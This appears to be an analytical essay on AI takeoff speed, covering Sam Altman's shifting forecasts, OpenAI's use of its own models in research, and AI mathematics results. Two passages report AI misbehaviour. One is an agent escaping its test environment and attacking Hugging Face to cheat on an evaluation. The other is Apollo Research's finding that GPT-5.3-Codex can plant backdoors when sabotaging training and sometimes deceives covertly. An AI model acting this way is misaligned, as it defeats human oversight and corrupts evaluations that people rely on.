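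A takeoff's continuity is separate from its speed, and both are separate from the timeline. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* names all three in its title. A takeoff could also be discontinuous but slow, for example if a lab reached AGI in a single leap and then needed thirty years to get much further.

A lab that released a new model every month, each 10% better than the last on some measure, would improve nearly tenfold in two years without any one release standing out. Astral Codex Ten compares this kind of progress to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but dangerous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes a similar point about economic history, which can look smooth or abrupt depending on the scale of the graph. The Industrial Revolution looks like an explosion on a graph of the last ten thousand years, but it also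 fits a single curve on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed mainly about whether smooth progress in the technology would produce smooth effects. Yudkowsky granted that progress is always continuous on some measure, but an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the uranium pile was almost a reactor and still had little use. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will build every generation of AI to be as useful as possible, so usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that the step from chimpanzees to humans still showed that a small change in design can open up many fields at once.

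Events up to the end of 2026 have not settled this. AI has become superb at some mathematics but still fails four in ten everyday errands. This favours Christiano's view, because it doesn't look like the result of one small change that brings every ability at once. But these systems have not transformed the economy as he expected AI slightly worse than AGI to do. Either they are further from AGI than Altman believes, or almost-AGI is less useful than Christiano thought.

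## What Altman had said before, what he has said since, and how far to rely on it

Altman's remark about a "faster takeoff than I originally thought" was a firmer version of something he had already said. In January 2025 he wrote that a fast takeoff had become more plausible to him, and in June 2025 that the takeoff had started. His earlier views are harder to establish, because in 2023 he mostly described the takeoff he wanted, and during 2024 he changed what he meant by AGI.

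### The takeoff Altman wanted in 2023

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, Altman sorted possible futures into four, combining short or long timelines with a slow or fast takeoff. He wrote, in the text preserved on the AI Alignment Forum, that "many of us think the safest quadrant" is short timelines with a slow takeoff. He argued that a slow takeoff would give people time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt. Short timelines would make coordination easier and leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that the first AGI could use at once.

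Readers on the forum LessWrong disagreed about the overhang. One argued that if AGI came very soon, labs would not yet be using all the computing power they could buy, so the overhang would be large. Another thought Altman had a pause in mind. If everyone stopped work for ten years, chips would improve so much that somebody could then run AGI on a small cluster or even a laptop. A third asked why Altman would later raise money to manufacture more chips if he was worried about having too many, and suspected that he had found a safety argument for what he already wanted to do. That suspicion about his motives is fair, but it doesn't establish what he expected to happen.

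The safest future is not necessarily the most likely one, and in the same 2023 essay Altman was already forecasting that the transition would end quickly. He wrote that even if it began slowly, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages".

A month later he discussed the four futures with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?*, a forum post with transcribed extracts, quotes him calling a slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world". He said OpenAI had "optimized the company to have maximum impact in that world", and added, "I'm very afraid of the fast take-offs." The phrase "most likely good world" could mean the most likely of the good outcomes or the outcome most likely to be good. Under either reading, he was not saying that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one.

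### A "long continuation" in 2024

Altman talked to Fridman again in March 2024. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he called the question of when AGI would arrive "very poorly formed", but expected "quite capable systems" by the end of the decade and possibly sooner. He thought AGI had to make the world economy feel materially different, which GPT-4 had not done. Fridman asked whether that meant a change on the scale of the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control, and Altman answered, "No, definitely not".

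That September he wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days (!)", and that it might take longer. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 just under fourteen. Counting from the post, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038. Altman gave a timeline for superintelligence but did not forecast how long it would take to follow AGI.

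He came closest to giving one in December 2024, at the New York Times DealBook Summit. He said that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", and that "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence" would follow. He added that perhaps not much would change for the first couple of years. Heath observed in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* that OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they had once called AGI.

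Nine months earlier, Altman had said that AGI should visibly change the economy, but now he expected the world to go on mostly as before after AGI arrived. The two statements conflict unless he had changed his definition of AGI. Lowering the standard for AGI also makes the takeoff longer, even if AI improves at the same rate, because the takeoff is then measured from an earlier point.

This is still the best candidate for what he "originally thought", since it is his only clear public statement about the gap. His dates from that autumn allow a rough estimate of its length. Heath reports that Altman had recently teased that AGI could come as early as 2025. If AGI had come at the end of that year, and superintelligence 2,000 to 5,000 days after his September post, the takeoff would have lasted roughly four to twelve years. In February 2026 he said AGI was "pretty close" and early superintelligence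 perhaps a couple of years away, which leaves a gap of about two years at most. His dates therefore imply a shorter takeoff than before, though he never did this subtraction in public, and an "early version" of superintelligence may be much less capable than full superintelligence.

### The change of mind in 2025

On 31 January 2025, about two months after DealBook, Altman and his colleagues answered questions on Reddit. McKay, in *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, quotes him as saying that a fast takeoff is "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago". The blog of the headset maker VIVE also quotes his next sentence: "probably time to write something about this..." A couple of years earlier would be early 2023, when he was writing about the safest quadrant.

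He was answering a question about recursive self-improvement, according to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman: OpenAI has been on the 'wrong side of history'* (2025). So on that occasion he did connect a faster takeoff with AI that improves AI, which he did not do in his quoted remarks in New Delhi. VIVE took his answer as a sign that OpenAI's internal research might point to exponential improvement, and The Decoder drew a similar inference a year later. Both inferences go beyond his quoted words.

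"More plausible" is also compatible with "a long continuation". Altman gave no figure, but someone who raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 10% to 30% finds it much more plausible than before and still expects a slow one.

Altman did write about it that June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, though that may not be the piece he had in mind. It opens, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can come back.) He wrote that scientists were already telling OpenAI that AI made them two or three times more productive, and that faster AI research might be AI's most significant use. If a decade of research could be done in a year or a month, he wrote, the rate of progress would obviously be very different.

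He then said that existing tools would help OpenAI find new insights and build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from an AI updating its own code entirely by itself. He also described other self-reinforcing loops. Income from AI was paying for more data centres, and robots might eventually mine minerals, drive lorries and run factories to make more robots and chips.

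Yet he expected the whole process to follow "one smooth curve" and to feel "impressive but manageable" to people living through it. Eight months later, in New Delhi, he called the takeoff "stressful and anxiety-inducing", a change in mood at least as clear as the change in his forecast.

In the essay, Altman wrote that the takeoff was under way in June 2025, though he did not yet think anyone had built AGI. So he doesn't always use "takeoff" to mean the period between AGI and superintelligence. This makes it a little more likely that in February he meant only faster progress in general, though the better reading is still that he meant a shorter gap between AGI and superintelligence.

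### Why the wording may have hardened

Altman was already calling a fast takeoff more plausible in January 2025. He was more confident in New Delhi in February 2026, when he said that takeoff was "going to be" faster.

*Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), a transcript of an interview two months later with the chief executive of the payments company Stripe, contains a likely reason. Altman said the models had become "really good", especially at programming, "starting late last year, very early this year". He said they seemed to have crossed some threshold, and each week now felt a little different from the last. He had wondered why several companies crossed it at about the same time. His answer was a mixture of stronger reasoning, more data, more feedback from programmers, and the encouragement that rivals take from knowing that something is possible.

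If he is right about the dates, the improvement came just before he spoke in New Delhi. It would also help explain why OpenAI's forecast went out of date so quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) predicted that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones from 2028. Little more than three months later, in New Delhi, Altman credited an OpenAI model with solving research problems that professional mathematicians had posed. Altman has not publicly tied his change of mind to any of this, and a threshold in the models' usefulness to programmers does not measure takeoff speed.

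The dates Altman gave changed less than his descriptions of what AI models would be able to do by then. In late 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be "very surprised" if there were no "extraordinarily capable models" by 2030, Fortune reported. In March 2024 he had expected only "quite capable" ones by about the same date. Neither statement conflicts with his February 2026 keynote, because he would naturally expect something to be possible before the date by which he would be surprised not to see it.

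### From "spiritual" AGI to the eve of the singularity

Altman's other statements in 2026 are harder to reconcile. Early in the year he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though probably not a big one. The Verge reprinted both remarks in a short item, *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

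The corrected version, in which AGI still needs a lot of breakthroughs, fits with Altman calling AGI "pretty close" in New Delhi, as long as those breakthroughs come quickly. It fits badly with his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, in which he was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", because needing a lot of breakthroughs means not fully knowing how to build it.

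He has also put the present in several different places:

| Date | Altman's words | Where they put the present |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "the takeoff has started" | In the takeoff |
| February 2026 | "going to be a faster takeoff" | Before it, or early in it |
| April 2026 | "somehow in the takeoff" | In the takeoff, perhaps since January |
| July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | In the singularity |
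| December 2026 | "on the eve of the singularity" | Just before the singularity |

The April remark deserves little weight because Altman was playing along with a joke by his host, Collison. Collison had said that Stripe had "arbitrarily decided" the singularity began on 1 January, which made that day, 29 April, day 119. Altman said this felt like "a reasonable enough guess" and that he wouldn't fight it. Taken literally, his answer would put the start of the takeoff at least six months after he had announced it.

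In July he was more emphatic. He told the Relentless podcast that "this is the moment", and that for the first time in over a decade he was thinking about what to do next. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reported the remark alongside an incident from the week before, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group objected that the agent had not set its own goals and could not sustain itself, and that OpenAI had been able to shut it down. This is a good reply to Elon Musk, who wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post that mentioned the attack. It is weaker against Altman, because his quoted remarks do not rely on the incident.

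By December Altman was again saying that the singularity was near but had not begun. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he would not make a confident prediction about 2029. He also described "full" recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pressed, and wanted limits on it. This agrees with his June 2025 essay, which described only a larval form of self-improvement. But it conflicts with his July statement that we were already in the singularity, if he meant the same thing by the word both times. The most charitable reading is that in July he meant a gradual process, like the one in his essay, and in December a sharper break still to come. Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold, so nobody can check either statement, and both are little evidence about the speed of takeoff.

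In August 2026, Altman conceded that he had been wrong about how fast AI would disrupt the economy, which he put down to economic inertia. That does not contradict a faster takeoff in AI capabilities. The admission is still slightly odd, because he had already said at DealBook in 2024 that disruption would take longer than people think because "there's a lot of inertia in society", and he said much the same in New Delhi. Evidently he had underestimated a delay that he knew about. The admission would be a more serious problem for his claim that AGI is close if he still held, as he did in March 2024, that AGI has to change the economy.

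### Scoring his predictions

*The Gentle Singularity* has one sentence about each of three years. The 2025 sentence described something Altman thought had already happened, the arrival of agents that could do "real cognitive work", so the forecast to check for that year is the one in *Reflections*.

| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| In 2025 the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | January 2025 | Partly right, and early |
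| 2026 will likely bring systems that can work out novel insights | June 2025 | Right |
| 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | Not yet due |

Agents started work in 2025, mainly as programmers, but Altman dates the real improvement to the very end of that year. In April 2026 he said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was perhaps "10% of the way there" for computer work other than coding. Any material change in companies' output in 2025 was therefore limited to programming and came late in the year. Altman had written only that this "may" happen, so his forecast is hard to prove wrong and not very informative.

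Altman's forecast for 2026 came true. OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem needed ideas that mathematicians had not found in decades of trying, which is a novel insight by any ordinary definition. Toby Ord's complaint that AI rarely asks powerful questions does not count against the forecast, because Altman predicted only systems that could "figure out" insights. He also said "likely", which made this forecast riskier than the other two.

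Altman's forecast about robots doesn't come due for another year. Even then it will be hard to score, because industrial robots have done tasks in the real world for decades and he did not say which new tasks he had in mind. The essay's remaining forecasts are for 2030 or later, or have no dates. None of the forecasts that have come due concerned the length of the takeoff. His success with the 2026 forecast is a reason to take him seriously on what the next models will do, but a much weaker reason to trust him on how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

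### What he sees and what he sells

Altman sees models before the public does. In his conversation with Collison, he recalled that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it. He said staff used it every day and knew it was dramatically better than anything outside the company, but they also asked each other, "are we engaging in collective psychosis?" Almost nobody else knew about the model, so there was no outside feedback to keep them "in check or sane".

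They were right about GPT-4. But the secrecy that gave them their knowledge also cut them off from people who might have corrected them, and Altman was in a similar position when he gave his "inside view" in February 2026. Early access is most useful for predictions about the next few months, because he could already have seen a model that OpenAI will release in the summer but not one that somebody will build after AGI.

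He also has a commercial interest in these predictions, because investors will pay more for OpenAI if they think superintelligence is near and that whoever leads now will get there first. TechCrunch, reporting his Reddit answer, called him "notorious for overpromising" and noted that OpenAI was then reportedly preparing one of the largest financing rounds in history, while fighting the impression that it was losing ground to Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. In *Reflections* he wrote that the company had not expected to need "such a crazy amount of capital". By April 2026 he was describing the construction of computing capacity as the most expensive infrastructure project the world had ever undertaken, and OpenAI had signed 20-year agreements for power and land.

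Altman sometimes plays down AI's progress, though, which we would not expect if he were simply talking up the company. In March 2024 he told Fridman that "none of us have seen AGI". In January 2025 he helped to raise expectations with *Reflections*, but later that month, when rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, he told fans to lower them (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

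Modest forecasts can also serve a company's interests. When Altman said in December 2024 that AGI would matter less than people thought, OpenAI had a profit-sharing contract with Microsoft. Heath writes that OpenAI could potentially get out of sharing its profits by declaring AGI, though not by declaring superintelligence. OpenAI therefore had a reason to present AGI as near and undramatic, and superintelligence as much further off. This weakens the comparison with 2026, because if the contract helped to shape the "long continuation", part of the apparent change in his forecast may be a change in what it suited him to say.

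General warnings about AI's dangers can work as marketing, so the common defence of Altman, that such warnings make poor marketing, fails. In January 2023 he said that if AI went badly it would be "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in Fortune. Two years later OpenAI was planning its enormous financing round, so the warning had evidently not frightened investors away. A technology that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors wanted a powerful technology.

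There is more reason to believe Altman's remark in New Delhi about a fast takeoff, because it was awkward for him to make. He had written in 2023 that a slower takeoff was easier to make safe and that labs might need to slow down together at critical moments. He had also told Fridman that OpenAI was built for a world of slow takeoffs, and that fast ones frightened him. Saying in 2026 that the takeoff will be fast implies that the company's bet on safety is going badly, and it invites people to ask why OpenAI is not slowing down. If he had only wanted to sell OpenAI's products, he could have promised "extremely capable models" and stopped there. The admission has done him little harm so far, since nobody can hold him to the 2023 essay.

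*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raised a different worry. It compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to act on climate change once the crisis is certain. Even if such a company is honest, its profits may bias it towards waiting for a final proof that never comes. A similar bias would make Altman slow to admit that a dangerous takeoff was coming, rather than inclined to hype one.

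Critics can find a motive for nearly anything Altman says. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* points out that OpenAI's belief in gradual progress, and in learning about safety from products already in use, suits its commercial strategy. Expressing alarm also helps the company, because it makes the product sound powerful. Altman expected people such as the investor Marc Andreessen to treat his calls for regulation as an attempt to shut out competitors, a charge he denied to Fridman in 2024. Each of these suspicions may be justified, but finding a motive for every statement doesn't show which ones are false.

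Results are a better test. If OpenAI just inflated its forecasts, they should keep turning out too high. Its forecast about agents in 2025 was somewhat too high, but its November 2025 forecast was much too low, at least in mathematics. It had promised "very small discoveries" for the year in which a Millennium Prize problem was solved. Two misses in opposite directions are too few to establish that Altman is a good forecaster, but they are evidence against the idea that he only exaggerates. He has never given a checkable figure for how long the takeoff will last.

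## How OpenAI was using its own models in research

On 5 February 2026, fifteen days before Altman spoke in New Delhi, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". OpenAI said the model did a good deal of debugging, monitoring and data analysis for the people building it. The company gave no example of the model choosing a research direction, and in its safety tests it rated the model below a mid-career engineer.

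### What GPT-5.3-Codex did

A lab produces many versions of a model before the one it releases, and OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to work on later ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) gives examples from training, testing and deployment.

Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run. Codex also tracked patterns throughout the run, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes. It built applications that let researchers see exactly how the new model behaved differently from earlier ones.

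During testing, one researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per user instruction. The model came up with simple text searches to estimate how often it asked for clarification and how often users seemed pleased or annoyed. It ran them over all the session logs and reported that it made more progress per turn and asked fewer questions. Other test results looked strange, so a data scientist worked with the model to build new ways of processing and plotting them. Codex then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

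For deployment, engineers used Codex to adapt the harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools. When users ran into odd failures, staff used Codex to find bugs in how the harness presented information to the model and to work out why the system rarely reused earlier computation. During the launch, the model adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic changed.

Some headlines said Codex had built itself. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement, because some other software firms already used AI to manage deployments, debug code and handle test results. That is a fair description of the tasks, but most firms use AI to work on other products, while the bugs Codex fixes at OpenAI can make the next Codex better.

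OpenAI did not list the decisions it kept for people, but in most of its examples a staff member had the question and Codex helped answer it. Codex came closest to running something by itself when it adjusted chips to match traffic. No example shows Codex deciding what data to train on, how large a model to build or when to release it. People also made the safety decisions, with OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judging whether the safeguards against hackers misusing the model were good enough.

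OpenAI described a "powerful acceleration" of its research, engineering and product teams, and said many of its researchers and engineers found their jobs fundamentally different from two months earlier. It did not say how much time the model had saved.

### The thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement are among the risks it covers. The framework sets two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical.

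OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, equates High with "a performant mid-career research engineer". Under the framework's April 2025 version, a model reached High if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them such an engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024.

The Critical level meant fully automated AI research. A model could reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. If a model reached this level, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

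OpenAI ruled out High for GPT-5.3-Codex based on two tests. In Monorepo-Bench, the model had to reproduce changes that programmers had made to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests checked whether its code worked. OpenAI-Proof Q&A consisted of 20 problems from the company's research and engineering, such as a training run that behaved oddly for no obvious reason. Each had taken a team more than a day to solve. The model had to find the cause from the old code and records.

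GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the first test and slightly worse on the second. The second test had only 20 problems, so one or two of them could account for the difference. But neither result suggests that the model had suddenly become much better at research.

One possible explanation for such a large speedup at OpenAI is that staff learned to get more out of abilities that earlier models already had. The model may also have helped through skills that neither test measures, and some of its other scores support this. It scored 13 points higher than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, but less than half a point higher on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. Monitoring training runs and searching through logs is largely command-line work.

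Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found a clearer improvement in the ability to sabotage AI research. When told to sabotage another model during training, for example by planting a hidden backdoor, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and did better than experienced machine-learning practitioners. The tasks were short and explicitly asked for sabotage, and they didn't test whether the model could hide it from realistic monitoring. Apollo also found that the model deceived people covertly, but rarely. Still, a model that debugs its successor's training is well placed to tamper with it, so this ability becomes more dangerous as labs give models more of the work.

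### The intern and the researcher

OpenAI had set two public targets in an October 2025 livestream. It wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the second system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI". Altman called both dates "plausible" and the goals the "core thrust of our research program", as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

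On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company was judging by its own metrics. The definition is also easy to satisfy because it sets no minimum success rate. A system that finished one such task in three would arguably qualify, even though few researchers would accept that rate from a human intern.

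By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, the most specific figure the company gave. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Three agents might each spend a day on a bug that a good engineer would find in a morning. The figure does show that agents had become a routine part of research at OpenAI, with people deciding what needed doing and agents taking on limited pieces of it.

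An intern in this sense could still fall short of the High threshold. Doing a well-defined task for a few days is one part of an engineer's job, and a mid-career engineer is also expected to notice which tasks need doing. The 2028 target of a fully automated AI researcher is nearly what the Critical threshold describes.

Despite Altman's remark about a faster takeoff, OpenAI had not moved its second target date by September. It was still aiming to have an automated researcher by March 2028, the date it had chosen eleven months earlier. If Altman's new expectation had come from watching AI speed up OpenAI's research, it would have been natural for the company to set an earlier date. But companies don't revise targets every time an executive changes his mind, and OpenAI may prefer a date it can beat. Altman's view may also have changed before he set the target, since he had called a fast takeoff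 more plausible in January 2025.

### Seven out of ten

In the interview, Altman's main example of AI doing research was First Proof, a set of ten math problems that Stellar Moments misnames "FrontierProof". Eleven mathematicians posted the problems on 5 February, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and gave everyone about a week to solve them with AI. The problems were lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger one.

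According to Stellar Moments, Altman described the problems as unsolved, but the mathematicians had already proved all ten and kept their answers encrypted until the deadline. Solving a problem that someone has solved privately is a different achievement from solving one that nobody has solved. The problems were still certainly hard, since OpenAI wrote that at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

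Altman's count was also too high. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published on the day of the interview, said that at least five of the company's ten proofs were probably correct. A week earlier Pachocki had said six, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI then withdrew its proof of problem 2 after mathematicians found it was wrong. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* later also put the number of correct proofs at five.

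| When | Who was counting | OpenAI proofs thought correct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Pachocki | 6 |
| 20 February | OpenAI | At least 5, with several others under review |
| 20 February | Altman, in New Delhi | 7 |
| Later in 2026 | Scientific American | 5 |

Altman may have been counting some of the proofs that experts were still checking, or he may have misremembered. There is no official score. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch* that the organisers did not grade the first round. The figure of five is an informal consensus. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, needed proofs of undisputed status and used only three of OpenAI's, treating those for problems 4 and 6 as correct and the one for problem 2 as flawed.

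The model also had some help from OpenAI's staff, although the rules barred people from giving mathematical input. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand parts of some proofs. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that the process was "not as clean as we would like". Choosing among attempts takes mathematical judgement, so a model working alone might have scored lower.

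Five was still a strong result for February 2026. In the organisers' own trials, the best public models had proved only problems 9 and 10, and a proof almost identical to that of problem 9 already existed. Outside groups that linked several public models together solved one more. OpenAI's model also solved 9 and 10 first, then 6, and two days later 4, while the company was still training it. Google's system, Aletheia, solved about six, and the two companies' systems together may have solved eight. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not involved, had expected less, though he complained that AI had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

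OpenAI's post described an unreleased model that was still improving, which also supports The Decoder's inference that the company already had better models than those it had released. This is good evidence that Altman's "inside view" rested on something the public could not yet use. But OpenAI did not say in the post that the model had helped to build itself, so First Proof doesn't support The Decoder's other claim, that internal AI was bringing AGI closer by speeding up development.

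### From ten problems to 722 manuscripts

For the second round of First Proof, in May and June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists as anonymous referees. They first discarded problems that models could solve too easily, then gave the remaining ten to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses that called public models. For seven of the ten, at least one of the four systems produced an acceptable proof.

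A new approach to a problem about random processes impressed the referees, but no system made substantial progress on one in geometry. Three systems solved another problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published, and several solutions reused that paper's wording, and even its labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues also found that the systems tended to write out the routine steps in great detail and treat the hardest ones superficially.

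In the third round, in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven out of ten problems right, working for up to 24 hours without help and with two or three referees for each proof. ProofCouncil, one of the academic harnesses from the second round, got nine. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports both scores. Astra's score matched the seven out of ten that Altman had claimed eight months earlier, but on different problems and under much stricter conditions.

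By then AI was solving open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, presented results on problems where nobody had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

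In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with a similar result. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of 68 open conjectures with one attempt at each, and five (7%) after further attempts with larger budgets.

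AI solved 70% of the problems in First Proof but only 9% of these open problems. One explanation is that the First Proof problems all had fairly short human proofs, at most five pages in the first round and eight in the second, while an open problem may need a hundred pages or ideas that don't exist yet. The 9% rate is still extraordinary by any earlier standard, and it is a better guide to research than the First Proof rate because nobody can promise a researcher that an answer exists.

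### Why AI research is harder to automate than proof

These tests cover only part of what mathematicians do. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the first ten problems, explicitly left out choosing questions, inventing definitions and developing new theories. Abouzaid and colleagues think finding good conjectures and frameworks matters at least as much as proving things, and in June they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can find them.

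Another difficulty in AI research is the cost of finding out whether an idea works. The listed costs of settling three of the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* ranged from $154 to $617 an attempt, and the longest attempt took 41 hours. A proof that comes with code a computer can check costs very little to confirm. A new method for training large models may look convincing on paper, but researchers often have to train a model with it to find out whether it helps.

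Suppose a lab has $10 million to spend and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. At $617 each, it can pay for about 16,000 attempts at a theorem and is practically certain to get a proof. If each test of a training idea costs $1 million, it can test only ten and has about a 10% chance of finding one that works. A model that produces ten thousand more ideas of the same quality doesn't improve those odds, because the lab can still test only ten. The budget, the success rate and the price of the training tests are invented.

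If a model picked better ideas, so that one in ten worked, the lab's chance of success would rise to about 65% for the same money. Judging which ideas are promising is therefore the most important skill for expensive experiments, and neither First Proof nor the October manuscripts measured it. A model that is good at mathematics might also have this judgement, since someone who understands why a method works can rule out many bad variants without testing them. But theory predicts the behaviour of large AI models much less reliably than it predicts what follows from a set of axioms.

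Much of AI research takes less time and computing to check than that. A programmer can time a faster piece of code in seconds, and researchers test many ideas on small models before trying them on large ones. Most of the work that OpenAI credited to GPT-5.3-Codex was easy to check in this way, such as finding bugs and summarising logs. This work can also save expensive computing, because an unnoticed fault may spoil a large training run. A model could therefore make OpenAI's research noticeably faster even if it were poor at choosing which large experiments to run.

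## How much AI speeds up AI research

The most thorough outside estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research is for Anthropic, not OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, thought AI was probably responsible for most of the change. A month earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration in its own research. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because people at the labs mean several things by "AI is accelerating our research".

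### Four kinds of faster

Someone who says AI is speeding up a lab's research may mean that staff feel faster, that they finish tasks sooner, that the lab's research as a whole progresses faster, or that AI does the research without people. Only faster progress by the whole lab is a research speed-up, which compares the pace of AI research with and without AI help.

People are poor judges of their own speed, so staff who feel faster may not be finishing their work sooner. This may be especially true when an agent does the typing and they spend part of the day waiting for it.

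Staff can also finish tasks sooner without the lab producing better models any sooner. Suppose AI lets a researcher make a chart in five minutes instead of a day. If the next experiment can't start until a training run ends on Friday, finishing the chart early doesn't make the experiment start any earlier. The researcher may also spend the saved time making extra charts that nobody needs.

A lab can use AI to double its research pace while people still make every important decision. Engineers with computers work much faster than engineers with slide rules did, but people still decide where to build the bridge. So a large speed-up is weak evidence that AI can do research alone, and the absence of full automation is equally weak evidence that the speed-up is small. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that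 AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that coding takes up 30% of a research cycle, the time from having an idea to knowing whether it works, and that AI makes coding ten times faster. A cycle that used to take 100 days now takes 70 days for everything else and 3 days for coding. It runs 100 ÷ 73, or about 1.4, times as fast. In general,

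speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

where s is the share of the cycle that AI accelerates and k is how many times faster that share becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the cycle that AI accelerates | That share 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |

If coding is 30% of the work in a research cycle, making it instant makes the cycle only 1.43 times as fast. If AI can do 80% of the work ten times as fast, the cycle runs about 3.6 times as fast. Once AI is several times faster than people at one part of the job, a lab gains more by using it for other parts than by making it even faster at that one.

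The real gain is larger than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that researchers keep working the same way. In practice, they can start a second experiment while the first one runs. They can also change their methods to rely more on the steps that have become faster, for example by coding twenty variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to code.

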